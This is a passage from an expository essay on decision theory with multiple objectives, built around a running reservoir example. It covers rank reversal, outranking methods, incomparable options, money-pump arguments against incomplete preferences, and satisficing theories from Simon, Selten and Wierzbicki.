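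A meaningful zero on every scale can also allow rankings other than dictatorship, even without a common unit. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) is about continuous rankings, in which tiny changes in scores never cause sudden jumps. If no score is negative, the ranking must come from raising each score to a fixed power and multiplying the results, much like the product rule that selected plan B. If scores can be negative, only dictatorship is left, so a manager who counts flooded fields as negative farm output can't use the product rule.

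### Letting irrelevant options count

The Borda count does not satisfy the independence condition. For each objective, the worst option gets one point, the next worst gets two, and so on. The option with the highest total across all objectives wins.

Suppose plans are ranked on each objective and get one point for last place, two for the next place up, and so on. Plan P is better for farms, and plan Q is better for fish and power, so Q wins by 5 points to 4. If we add plan R, which is worse than P on every objective but better than Q for farms, P and Q tie at 7 points each. If we also add plan S, which ranks just below R on every objective but above Q for farms, P leads by 10 to 9. This change in the order of P and Q is called rank reversal. It happens even though neither plan has changed and nobody would choose R or S, because P dominates both.

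This happens because the count uses the number of options ranked between P and Q to measure how far apart they are. With R and S on the list, P seems far better than Q for farms. Removing dominated plans before counting would fix this example, but adding undominated plans can also reverse a Borda ranking.

Rank reversal also affects the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method in which people say how many times better one item is than another. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace the study of the problem to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option can change the order of the original ones. In the method's older form, the scores on each objective are shares of a fixed total, so adding an option changes the shares of all the others. Wedley (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*,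 discusses a stranger case, in which removing an objective on which all the options score the same reverses their order.

Thomas Saaty, who invented the method, and his colleague Luis Vargas replied that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. A new plan can do this by revealing that much better results are possible for fish, but the argument is weak when the new option copies an existing one. Saaty and Vargas also proposed scoring options against the best one on each objective instead of dividing up a total, which makes reversals less likely. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) report that methods that multiply scores avoid most of the reversals found in methods that add them.

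Turning rankings into numbers causes a related problem, because the choice of numbers can change the order. For a study of living quarters in deep space, NASA asked astronauts to compare 20 features in pairs and say which in each pair mattered more. Under a NASA manual, "more important" counted as twice as important. Mazurek and Calvo recalculated the results for six of the features. With a factor of 2, trash removal came just ahead of a table for the main room, by 0.163 to 0.162. With a factor of 6, the same answers put the table ahead, by 0.147 to 0.137. The stakes were small, and an alternative formula, the geometric mean, gave the two features equal scores whatever the factor. But NASA chose the factor of 2, and the astronauts' answers gave no reason to prefer it to 6.

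### Leaving some options unranked

Outranking methods give up the demand for a complete and transitive ranking. Bernard Roy developed the best-known family, ELECTRE, in France in the late 1960s, after running into practical difficulties with utility functions. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, describes the oldest version, ELECTRE I. One option outranks another if it passes two tests:

- **Concordance.** The objectives on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight.
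- **Non-discordance.** On no other objective does it fall behind by more than a set amount, the veto threshold.

The weights here work like votes and don't measure how much of one objective is worth a unit of another. The method never compares a gap in farm water with a gap in fish habitat, but it requires the manager to judge which gaps on a single objective are large.

Suppose the four original plans also have scores for power. Each objective has one vote, two votes out of three are enough, and a gap of more than 7 points is a veto.

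| Plan | Farms | Fish | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |

B outranks A because it is better for fish and power, and it trails A by 5 on farms, which is not enough for a veto. B also outranks C and D. A is better than C for farms and power, but it trails C by 8 on fish, which is enough for a veto. C is better than A only for fish, so the method ranks neither above the other.

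ELECTRE I then selects a shortlist, called the kernel. No option on the shortlist outranks another, and every option left off is outranked by at least one on it. With all four plans, the shortlist is B alone, but this depends on the thresholds. If a gap of more than 4.5 were a veto, B would no longer outrank A or C, and the shortlist would be A, B and C, the same three plans that dominance leaves. Bouyssou accepts that there are no "true" weights or thresholds to discover, and advises analysts to try a range of values.

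Cycles can still occur. In the earlier example, with equal votes, a two-thirds majority and no vetoes, X outranks Y, Y outranks Z and Z outranks X. ELECTRE I treats the options in such a cycle as a single option. With a threshold above two thirds, none of the three outranks another.

The shortlist can also depend on irrelevant options. Under the 7-point veto, if only C and D are available, D outranks C because it is better for farms and power and its 6-point deficit on fish is too small for a veto. The shortlist is then D alone. If plan A becomes available, it outranks D but not C, so the shortlist changes to A and C, even though D still outranks C.

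## Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

ELECTRE leaves plans A and C unranked because its rule about votes and vetoes doesn't determine how they compare. A manager can also leave them unranked after thinking hard about farms and fish and concluding that neither plan is better and that they are not equally good.

Incommensurability is the lack of a common scale between values, whereas options are incomparable if there is no true statement of how they compare overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the idea of a missing common measure to Greek mathematics. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but the diagonal is clearly longer. Things without a common measure can therefore still be ranked.

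In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) give the example of two candidates for a university post. One has a citation index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. The first is clearly the better researcher and the second the better teacher. They argue that there is no overall scale of academic quality, so nobody can say whether a lead of 22 in citations outweighs a deficit of 3 in teaching. They conclude that selectors who consider only these two candidates must choose on the basis of either research or teaching.

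That conclusion seems too strong. If another candidate had 61 and 10, hardly any committee would prefer the one with 62 and 4. Hardly any manager would choose plan A (10, 2) over a plan scoring (9, 9), although neither dominates the other. The philosopher Donald Regan has used such judgements to argue that a common measure must exist. But a rough measure can rank some pairs without ranking all of them.

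### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the manager has no preference between A (10, 2) and C (2, 10). Engineers find a way to add a little fish habitat to plan A without making farms worse off. The new plan, A+, scores (10, 3) and is better than A. If A and C were equally good, A+ would also be better than C. But the manager may find it just as hard to choose between A+ and C, and if that judgement is right, A and C are not equally good.

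The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Its best-known version comes from Joseph Raz, who compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better need not make it better than the musical one. In 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later developed the trade-off method with Keeney.

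Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who can save their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims only. The person would rather have the counselling than not, but the offer doesn't make saving the father the better choice. Even in small decisions, someone who can't choose between bowling and a picnic may still be unable to choose when the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents.

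A single choice of A over C doesn't show whether a person prefers A, is indifferent, or has what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a preferential gap. This weakens a common defence of completeness, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes as "people, in the end, make choices", because people have to do something even when they have no preference. An observer can test for indifference by improving one option slightly and asking again, since someone who was indifferent should now prefer the improved option.

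Evidence about how people answer such questions is harder to interpret. Their stated preferences change even over short periods, but *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that an economist could treat random changes as noise around a complete ranking. Preferences also shift systematically with how a question is presented, as in the even swaps experiment. Random noise can't explain that, but a complete ranking combined with a consistent bias could, so these findings don't prove that preferences are incomplete.

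Bales and colleagues add that finite minds can't hold preferences over infinitely many outcomes. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if the question comes up. A calculator can add any two numbers someone enters without storing every sum. This reply answers the worry about finite minds, but it doesn't help with A and C, which the manager has already compared.

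### What explains the gap

Plan C, fixed at (2, 10), can be compared with a series of plans that starts at (2, 2), gains farm water until it reaches plan A at (10, 2), and then gains fish habitat until it reaches (10, 10). C dominates the first plan in the series, and the last plan dominates C. Between them lies a zone of plans that are not clearly better or worse than C. The dispute is about what is true of the plans in this zone, and the philosopher John Broome uses a series like this to describe it.

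Raz answers that the plans in the zone are neither better nor worse than C, nor equally good. On his view, the manager has no hidden fact to discover. Good reasons support each plan, and they justify choosing either. This view relies on the standard Amartya Sen called maximisation, under which a choice is justified if no available option is better. Sen's stricter standard, optimisation, requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every other, and neither A nor C meets it.

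Chang argues that the options are comparable, but in a fourth way besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". They can be on a par, as Mozart and Michelangelo may be in creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo to someone plainly less creative than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If one small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with all of them, including Michelangelo. The argument resembles the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, in which a series of seemingly harmless steps leads to a false conclusion. Chang thinks people can rationally choose either of two options that are on a par, and can create a new reason for one by committing to it. If the options were incomparable, she thinks neither choice would be justified.

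Broome thinks that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is neither true nor false that a plan in the zone is better than C. He argues from the zone's edges, which are surely blurred. If the zone were like Raz's, there should be plans near the (10, 10) end for which "C is better" is false while "this plan is better than C" is neither true nor false. Broome holds that any such plan would simply be better than C, so a zone like Raz's could not have blurred edges. He concludes that the whole zone must be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that many philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle behind this step. If Broome is right, it may be indeterminate which plan the manager is justified in choosing.

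The simplest explanation is that one plan is better, or they are equal, and the manager doesn't know which. *Multiple Objectives* (2001) takes a related view, rejecting incommensurability and arguing that people learn from experience how to set priorities among their goals. This is plausible for a new manager who has never seen a drought, but less so for someone who knows both options well and still can't rank them.

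The small-improvement argument doesn't settle the dispute, because a manager who merely doesn't know how the options compare would also hesitate between A+ and C. The main practical difference is that further study could reveal the right choice if the manager is ignorant, but there may be nothing more to find if Raz, Chang or Broome is right.

### Using a set of utility functions

A theory can represent gaps in a ranking of options without explaining why they exist. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes the dominant approach, which replaces the single utility function with a set of them. One option is better than another only if every function assigns it higher utility.

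Robert Aumann began the formal study of this problem in 1962 by removing completeness from the axioms of expected utility theory. He showed that, under suitable conditions, a single function can still respect every preference a person has. But it gives a number to every option, so it can't show where the gaps are. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can. They kept transitivity, a continuity condition and the axiom about mixing gambles from Harsanyi's theorem, which is known as independence. For any such preferences there is a set U of utility functions such that

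p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average of u under gamble p.

Suppose the manager uses weighted sums and considers any farm weight from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable, with no grounds for favouring one of them. A later section covers the different problem of having a true weight but not knowing it. Each plan's total changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so checking the two ends is enough.

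| Plan | Total with farm weight 0.3 | Total with farm weight 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ (10, 3) | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| A (10, 2) | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| B (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| C (2, 10) | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| D (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

A+ is better than A at both ends of the range of weights. C is better than both of them at one end and worse at the other, as the small-improvement argument requires. A larger improvement would settle the choice, because A is better than C at every weight once A's fish score rises above about 6.6. This precise boundary is an artefact of the model, since no real manager could say exactly where their hesitation would end.

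When the functions disagree, the manager needs a further rule. With the four original plans, the main candidates give different results:

- **Maximality.** Reject a plan only if some other plan is better according to every function. This removes D and permits A, B and C.
- **Levi's rule.** The philosopher Isaac Levi permitted an option only if it comes first according to at least one function in the set. This leaves A and C, because no weights select B. Levi allowed a further test, such as comparing worst cases, to choose among the options that remain.
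- **Caution.** Judge each plan by its lowest total. B wins with 5, against 4.4 for A and C.
- **Inertia.** Keep the current plan unless another is better according to every function. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) attributes this rule to Truman Bewley. A manager who inherits A keeps it, and so does one who inherits C.

Levi's rule excludes B because no way of resolving the conflict between farms and fish would favour it. A defender of B can reply that nobody can name a plan the manager should have chosen instead. This exclusion also depends on using only weighted sums to rank the plans. If the ranking functions included the product of the scores, B would come first on that function and Levi's rule would permit it. With only two options, maximality and Levi's rule give the same answer.

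Sets of functions also have an odd consequence for gambles. The coin toss between A and C averages (6, 6), which is better than B at every weight, so the manager must prefer the toss to B without preferring either A or C to B. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* introduces an axiom to rule this out, and proves that the axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. The paper drops independence. Anyone who keeps independence has to accept some preferences of this kind.

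### Hare's sealed envelopes

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised a related problem, now known as opaque sweetening. In a reservoir version, a clerk tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets plan A and which gets plan C. The clerk then improves the plan in the left envelope by one unit and seals both envelopes. The manager must pick an envelope, knowing all this except how the coin landed.

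| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | A+ (10, 3) | C+ (3, 10) |
| Right | C (2, 10) | A (10, 2) |

The left envelope offers an even chance of A+ or C+, and the right one offers an even chance of A or C. The left envelope therefore offers the same gamble as the right, but with both prizes improved. Its average total is 6.5 at every weight, compared with 6 for the right. Under Hare's view, called prospectism, the manager should take the left envelope.

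Comparing the envelopes state by state leads to a different conclusion. The manager is choosing between A+ and C if the coin landed heads, and between C+ and A if it landed tails, and has no preference in either case. Bales and colleagues defend a principle called Competitiveness. It permits an action if, in every possible state of the world, its result is no worse than that of any alternative, provided that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the action. By this principle, the manager may take the right-hand envelope, so Bales and colleagues reject prospectism.

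One argument for the state-by-state view is that the manager already knows that opening both envelopes would reveal no reason to prefer the left one. A defender of Hare can answer that the manager has to choose before opening them, when both envelopes offer the same chances of a farm plan and a fish plan and the only known difference is the extra unit.

Hare's case is stronger when the choice is repeated. If the manager faced a thousand such choices and the scores added up, always taking the left envelope would have about a 97% chance of giving more for both farms and fish than always taking the right. This doesn't settle what to do when the choice comes only once. *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that the difficulty goes beyond Hare's theory, since no decision theory for such preferences can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints all at once.

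### A money pump for incomplete preferences

A series of swaps can leave the manager with a worse plan, even when nothing is uncertain and no single swap is for a worse plan. Suppose the manager holds A+ (10, 3), and someone offers C (2, 10) in exchange. The manager has no preference between the two and accepts. The next offer is A (10, 2) in exchange for C, and the manager again has no preference and accepts. The manager now holds A, which is worse than A+.

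If the manager would then pay a small fee to turn A back into A+, the cycle could repeat and cost money each time. A set of preferences that allows this is called a money pump. Gustafsson argues that money pumps show incomplete preferences to be irrational. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that such arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

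These swaps are optional, so they are a poor way to exploit anyone. The manager might accept C and then keep it. A manager who knows both offers in advance can also refuse the first, and Gustafsson argues that rationality requires refusing it. On this argument, going from A+ to C to A is irrational as a whole, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The second swap is rational, because A+ is no longer available by then and the manager has no preference between C and A. The first swap must therefore be irrational, even if the manager would have kept C.

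This precaution protects the manager here, but Gustafsson describes another series of offers in which it is a weakness. The manager holds A+ and knows that four offers will come one after another. Accepting one ends the series, and refusing them all means keeping A+.

1. A, scoring (10, 2)
2. A still worse version of A, scoring (10, 1)
3. C, scoring (2, 10)
4. A worse version of C, scoring (2, 9)

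The manager reasons backwards from the fourth and last offer, where they have no preference between A+ and (2, 9) and might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending with (2, 9), which is worse than C, and can't lead to anything better than C, so the manager would accept C as a precaution. At the second offer, the choice is between taking (10, 1) now and C next, and the manager might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending with (10, 1), which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything better than A. So the manager accepts A at once, and ends up with one unit less of fish habitat than if they had refused every offer.

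**Sticking to a plan.** The obvious remedy is to decide at the start to refuse all four offers. Gustafsson examines six versions of this remedy. He objects to some because they require people to act against their preferences. He objects to others because anyone who changes their preferences to escape a pump concedes that the original ones were faulty. Neither objection applies to someone who keeps to a plan only as long as they don't prefer to abandon it. At the fourth offer, the manager doesn't prefer (2, 9) to A+, so refusing doesn't go against any preference.

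Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to keep to plans would block the pump, but he sees no basis for it. The manager ruled out (2, 9) at the start because C was better, but C is no longer available by the fourth offer. He also maintains that precaution applies even to people who are certain what they will do later. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because a manager who is sure they will refuse the last three offers would give up fish habitat to prevent a mistake that won't happen.

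*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a rule for choosing whole plans, aimed at preventing both sure losses and missed sure gains. In the two-swap example, the rule allows the manager to plan to keep A+ or to take C and keep it, but not to end with A. Considering whole plans also avoids a problem with inertia. If a manager holds A and can reach A+ only by taking C first, inertia blocks the first swap, but a plan to make both swaps is clearly better than staying with A.

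*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* is partly about designing AI agents that remain willing to shut down. In the discussion of the article, one critic objects that once an agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. The reply is that an agent choosing from A, A+ and C might take C one time and A+ another, so its choice of C doesn't reveal a lasting preference. Both points seem right. The agent has no fixed ranking, but an observer may be unable to tell while it carries out a plan.

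Broome is less worried about people ending up worse off. Someone who leaves music for law and later takes a lesser job in music may simply have changed their mind, which is not puzzling if they now reject the earlier decision. Switching careers also makes success less likely, because success in either one depends on staying with it.

Bales and colleagues suggest that people might avoid money pumps by taking their past decisions into account. One way to do this is never to accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. The manager may still swap A+ for C, but must then refuse A.

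This rule never blocks an improvement as long as the manager can always keep the current plan. Suppose the current plan is not worse than any plan the manager has turned down, and a better plan becomes available. If the new plan were worse than some rejected plan, that rejected plan would also be better than the current one, which contradicts the assumption. The manager can therefore accept the new plan, which will also not be worse than any plan turned down.

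The rule makes choice path-dependent. A manager who started with C may swap it for A, but one who gave up A+ to get C may not, even though both now have the same plan, the same preferences and the same offer. The standard of acceptability therefore depends on history, as it does when an aspiration level changes with experience.

Gustafsson would call this a sunk-cost fallacy, since A+ is no longer available and so shouldn't affect the choice. But when the manager has no preference between the remaining options, considering past options does no harm by the manager's own standards, and it prevents a sure loss.

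The rule works less well when options disappear. Suppose the manager gives up A+ for C, and then a damaged sluice gate makes C impossible, leaving only A and D. Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both, although A is better than D. The manager has to make an exception and take A.

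## Searching for an option that is good enough on every goal

A manager who can't rank plans A and C can still check each of them against a standard, as in Simon's procedure of 1955. With an aspiration level kᵢ for each objective, an outcome x is satisfactory if

xᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

A surplus on one goal never makes up for a shortfall on another. Plan A would fail at levels of (4, 4) even if it supplied ten times as much water. The two goals therefore don't have to be measured in a common unit.

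The rule accepts a plan with several possible outcomes only if all of them are satisfactory. Suppose plan B yields (5, 5) in most winters but (3, 5) in a very dry one. At levels of (4, 4), the rule rejects B, however rare very dry winters are. The manager doesn't have to estimate probabilities, but may reject a good plan because of a remote possibility.

Simon acknowledged that there may be no satisfactory option, or several. If there are several, the manager takes the first one found, which is why, at levels of (4, 4), a search that starts with D ends there and misses B. The loss is small only because B is only slightly better. If the list also contained a plan scoring (9, 9), the manager would still stop at D. (Whether stopping there can be rational is the subject of the next section.)

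### Raising and lowering the levels

Simon's principle that levels rise after easy searches and fall after hard ones helps with both problems. Rising levels leave fewer satisfactory options, and falling levels eventually make at least one option satisfactory. A manager who found D on the first attempt might ask for (5, 5) next season, when only B qualifies. After another easy success, the manager might ask for (6, 6), which no option meets.

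The principle doesn't specify which level should fall. If the manager lowers only the farm level, C is the first plan to qualify, when that level reaches 2. If the manager lowers only the fish level, A is the first to qualify, also at 2. Lowering both by one unit leads to B, as before. Each of the three undominated plans results from a different way of lowering the levels, so the manager has avoided choosing weights but faces much the same decision in choosing which levels to lower.

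The manager could also keep the levels at (6, 6) and look for more plans. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were very reluctant to choose from the options he allowed, and tried to invent safer ones. In his terms, a more persistent decision-maker responds to failure more by widening the search and less by lowering its levels. Finding the best degree of persistence requires knowing the cost of searching and the weight of each goal, and his procedure is meant for people who know neither.

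Later models make the adjustment precise, though usually for a single measure of success. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), a manager's aspiration level is the improvement in performance that a new option must promise. After each period it becomes

new level = α × (latest change in performance) + (1 − α) × (old level)

where α sets how fast the manager adjusts. With α = 0.5, a manager who wanted an improvement of 1 but saw performance fall by 3 has a new level of −1, and will accept a further decline. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at an option that no small change improves, and a negative level offers a way out. It also means that a run of bad results makes further bad results acceptable.

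A level that never falls causes a different problem. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. The learner picks the option with the highest value of

(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level)

When every option falls short, this formula favours options the learner has rarely tried. If the level is 0.9 and two machines pay out 60% and 30% of the time, their shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.6, so their values are equal when the better machine gets two thirds of the trials. The learner therefore keeps giving the worse machine about a third of its trials, however much evidence it collects. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues found that adjusting the level in light of the evidence reduced the loss, measured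 against always playing the best machine.

### Selten's aspiration adaptation theory

The German economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published a theory in 1962 that covers several goals and specifies which aspiration level changes. In a lecture, *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (2011), Selten illustrated it with a firm whose goals are profit and market share. The theory has no utility function and assumes that the goals can't be traded against each other at any fixed rate.

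Each goal has a scale of possible levels, and the combinations of levels form a grid. For the reservoir, let both scales run from 0 to 10 in whole numbers. A point on the grid is feasible if some available plan meets both levels. The manager doesn't know in advance which points are feasible, but can ask the engineers about one point at a time.

The manager also needs two kinds of priority. The urgency order lists the goals in the order in which the manager wants to raise their levels. The retreat variable is the goal whose level falls when a point is not feasible. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, restate the theory formally and note that the retreat variable need not be the least urgent goal. Both priorities may also differ from one part of the grid to another. The search then follows three rules:

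1. If the current levels are not feasible, lower the level of the retreat variable by one step and check again.
2. If they are feasible, raise the level of the most urgent goal by one step. If no plan can meet that, try the next most urgent goal.
3. If no single step up is feasible, stop and carry out a plan that meets the current levels.

Suppose the manager starts at (6, 6) with fish as the retreat variable. The fish level falls to 5, 4, 3 and finally 2, where plan A qualifies. The farm level can then rise from 6 to 10, and the search stops at (10, 2). Other starting points and priorities give different results:

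| Starting levels | Priority | Final levels | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 6) | Retreat on fish | (10, 2) | A |
| (6, 6) | Retreat on farms | (2, 10) | C |
| (4, 4) | Either urgency order | (5, 5) | B |
| (1, 1) | Farms more urgent | (10, 2) | A |
| (1, 1) | Fish more urgent | (2, 10) | C |

The manager has to change the retreat variable on the way from (6, 6) to B. Someone who always lowers the higher of the two levels, and lowers fish when they are equal, goes to (6, 5), then to (5, 5), and stops.

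The starting levels may come from the previous period, which makes the choice path-dependent. Two managers with the same plans and priorities can end up with A and B because one began at (1, 1) and the other at (4, 4). The theory doesn't explain where the first levels come from. In the software Hegelich and colleagues built, a human operator supplies them. The theory also allows the levels to fall to zero, so Hegelich and colleagues added minimum levels, which a later section covers.

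On this grid the search never ends with D, because whenever D meets the current levels, the manager can raise at least one of them by a step and B will still meet them all. The problem returns on a coarser grid. If the scales run in steps of 2, a manager at (4, 4) can try only (6, 4) and (4, 6), and no plan meets either. The search stops at (4, 4), where both B and D qualify, so the manager may carry out D.

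### What people do in experiments

In *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (2012), Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch had 63 people run a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. They knew which variables influenced which, and where there were delays, but had no numerical details. They could choose short-term goals, such as current profit or brand awareness, and set a level for each. The software told them whether those levels were feasible and whether they could set them higher.

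Selten reported in his lecture that the goals participants settled on for a period included more than one variable in 92% of cases. He tested the theory's predictions that people raise exactly one level when an increase is feasible, lower exactly one when the current levels are not feasible, and otherwise move on to the next period. He subtracted the share of all possible moves that each prediction allowed from its success rate, because a vague prediction is easy to get right. The scores were still high compared with those in similar research.

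Participants earned more the more often they chose goals that reflected how the market worked, which meant controlling profit, product quality and brand awareness together. The most successful participant did this in every period and made more than 94% of the highest possible profit. Participants who kept the same goals for longer also earned more. These are correlations, so participants who understood the market may simply have chosen better goals and had less reason to change them.

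In a second experiment, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. A comparison group set their investments directly, without stating any goals, and took more and more risk as calm periods went by. Participants who had to set goals kept their risk steadier. Selten's explanation is that setting a level for risk reminded them that they had learned nothing about crises from the calm periods. The result supports setting explicit levels, but gives little evidence on whether people should change them one at a time.

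The software in both experiments gave participants much of what the theory assumes, including reliable answers about what was feasible. Participants' pay also depended on total profit, so the goals were means to a single end. The results therefore don't show how people treat goals that matter for their own sake, such as farm water and fish habitat.

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2012), in *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory*, looked for the same behaviour without such help. They asked one group of people to describe their strategies and another group, computer science students, to write programs. Five judges then decided which strategies fitted the theory. Despite the paper's title, Rosenfeld and Kraus didn't build programs that follow the theory.

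One task was to buy a television cheaply. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to a shop cost 15. The best strategy is to buy as soon as a price is below 789, however many shops one has visited. On average, the judges found that 27.6 of 53 written strategies combined a target price with a limit on the number of shops, after which the person would buy the cheapest television seen so far. They found the same pattern in 29.2 of 41 programs. Rosenfeld and Kraus interpret this as a retreat from the original aspiration. The programs' total cost averaged about 830, including the visits, compared with about 790 for the best strategy.

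The other task was to set the price and quality of a monopolist's product. The judges classed an average of 15 of 20 written strategies and over 73% of 57 programs as consistent with the theory. This standard was generous because it included programs that searched for a good price but set quality by a fixed formula. If only programs that searched for both price and quality are counted, the share falls to about 39%. The judges also differed widely on some categories. One put 27 programs in the fixed-formula group and another put 7, although Rosenfeld and Kraus found no statistically significant differences between judges overall.

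They also studied negotiations over five or six issues, such as salary and working hours. In a typical offer, people raised their demands on about 1.3 issues and lowered them on about the same number, much as the theory predicts. In a simulated dispute over tobacco policy, the size of an aid fund accounted for half of the value at stake, but people revised their demands on other issues more often. People may also concede one issue at a time as a bargaining tactic, so the theory isn't the only possible explanation for these results.

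Together, these studies are good evidence that many people search one variable at a time and settle for less than the best. The evidence for the theory's more specific rules comes mainly from Selten's own experiments. Rosenfeld and Kraus left open whether strategies that fit the theory do better than others.

### Wierzbicki's reference-point method

Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, proposed a method for stating aspiration levels without the risk of accepting D, and described it as a conversation between a boss and their staff. The boss names a level for each objective. If the staff can exceed all the levels, they decide how to use the surplus. If they can't reach them, they come as close as possible. If the levels are just attainable, they deliver exactly those levels. The boss then accepts the plan or changes the levels. A computer model can take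 the place of the staff.

The staff choose by maximising an achievement function, which depends on the boss's levels. One of Wierzbicki's examples is

s(x) = the smaller of ρ × minᵢ(xᵢ − kᵢ) and Σᵢ(xᵢ − kᵢ)

The first part is the plan's worst surplus, or its largest shortfall if it misses a level, multiplied by a number ρ that the analyst picks. The second part is the sum of all the surpluses and shortfalls. With ρ = 3, the four plans score as follows:

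| Plan | Levels (4, 4) | Levels (6, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (10, 2) | −6 | −12 |
| B (5, 5) | 2 | −3 |
| C (2, 10) | −6 | −12 |
| D (4, 4) | 0 | −6 |

Plan B has the best score for both sets of levels. For levels of (4, 4), its surplus is 1 on each goal, so the function, which takes the smaller surplus, gives it a score of 1. For levels of (6, 6), it falls short by 1 on each goal, so its score is -1. The best score is positive if some plan exceeds all the levels and negative if no plan reaches them all.

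The boss can get any undominated plan by setting the levels equal to that plan's scores. If the levels are (10, 2), plan A scores 0 and every other plan scores less. The same is true of B at (5, 5) and C at (2, 10). No weighted sum of the raw scores would select B.

The achievement function determines whether the method can return a dominated plan. If the score rises whenever any one objective improves, the winner can't be dominated, because a plan that dominated it would have scored higher. The function above doesn't quite meet this condition. At levels of (6, 6), it has the same weakness as the Chebyshev rule, since a new plan scoring (5, 8) would tie with B. Wierzbicki proves that functions of this weaker kind exclude only plans that another plan beats on every objective.

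The same remedy works, but here it reduces the boss's control. Suppose the analyst adds a tenth of the sum of the surpluses to each score. At levels of (5, 5), a new plan scoring (4.9, 10) would then get 0.19 and beat B, which scores 0 and is exactly what the boss asked for. No function can avoid both problems completely, so the analyst has to choose between occasionally getting a dominated plan and occasionally getting one that narrowly misses a level.

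Comparing shortfalls on different goals also means that the choice of units can again affect which plan wins. At levels of (6, 8), B scores −9 and C scores −12, so B wins. If someone doubles every fish score and the fish level, B scores −18 and C still scores −12, so C wins. Under Simon's rule, the change would not affect the verdict on any plan. Wierzbicki treats the exact form of the function as a secondary matter for the analyst, since a boss who dislikes the result can change the levels and get another. That is a fair answer if the boss keeps asking for new proposals, but less so if the boss accepts the first one.

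To help the boss continue, the program also proposes one alternative for each objective. It raises that objective's level by the distance between the requested levels and the plan it found, then solves the problem again. A manager who asks for (10, 10) gets B, which is about 7.1 away. Raising the farm level to 17.1 produces A, and raising the fish level instead produces C, so one request is enough to find the whole frontier. If the requested levels are close to the frontier, the alternatives are close together. Wierzbicki recommends this approach when there are more than about three objectives, because mapping the whole frontier is no longer reasonable.

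Wierzbicki calls the method satisficing because the boss states aspirations, never has to supply a utility function, and usually accepts one of the proposals soon. He anticipates the objection that people satisfice because they lack the time to optimise, whereas his staff always optimise. He replies that the definition of efficient work can take the staff's limited time into account, and that nobody asks them to maximise value for the whole organisation.

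The objection is right about the computation. The staff rank all the plans by one measure and take the highest, so they are optimisers, although the boss's levels determine the measure. They also propose a plan even if it isn't good enough. With levels of (6, 6), they propose B, which misses both levels and which a satisficer would reject. The boss may still be a satisficer, who accepts a proposal if it reaches the levels and otherwise lowers them or asks for more plans. This boss is less likely than Simon's searcher to end up with D, but the staff have to compare all the plans.

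## Whether satisficing can be rational

Whether it is a mistake to stop at plan D and miss the better plan B depends on how much work it would have taken to find B. If engineers need six months to draw up each plan, stopping at D may be sensible, and satisficing is then a means of doing well overall. But if B is on the same desk as D and the manager still takes D, satisficing has become an end in itself, which is much harder to defend.

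### The best time to stop searching

In an appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon worked out when someone selling a house should stop waiting for a better offer. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price and sells if an offer reaches it. The best acceptance price equals the sale price the seller would get on average by refusing today's offers and setting the best acceptance prices from tomorrow on. The seller would lose money on average by accepting a lower offer or refusing a higher one.

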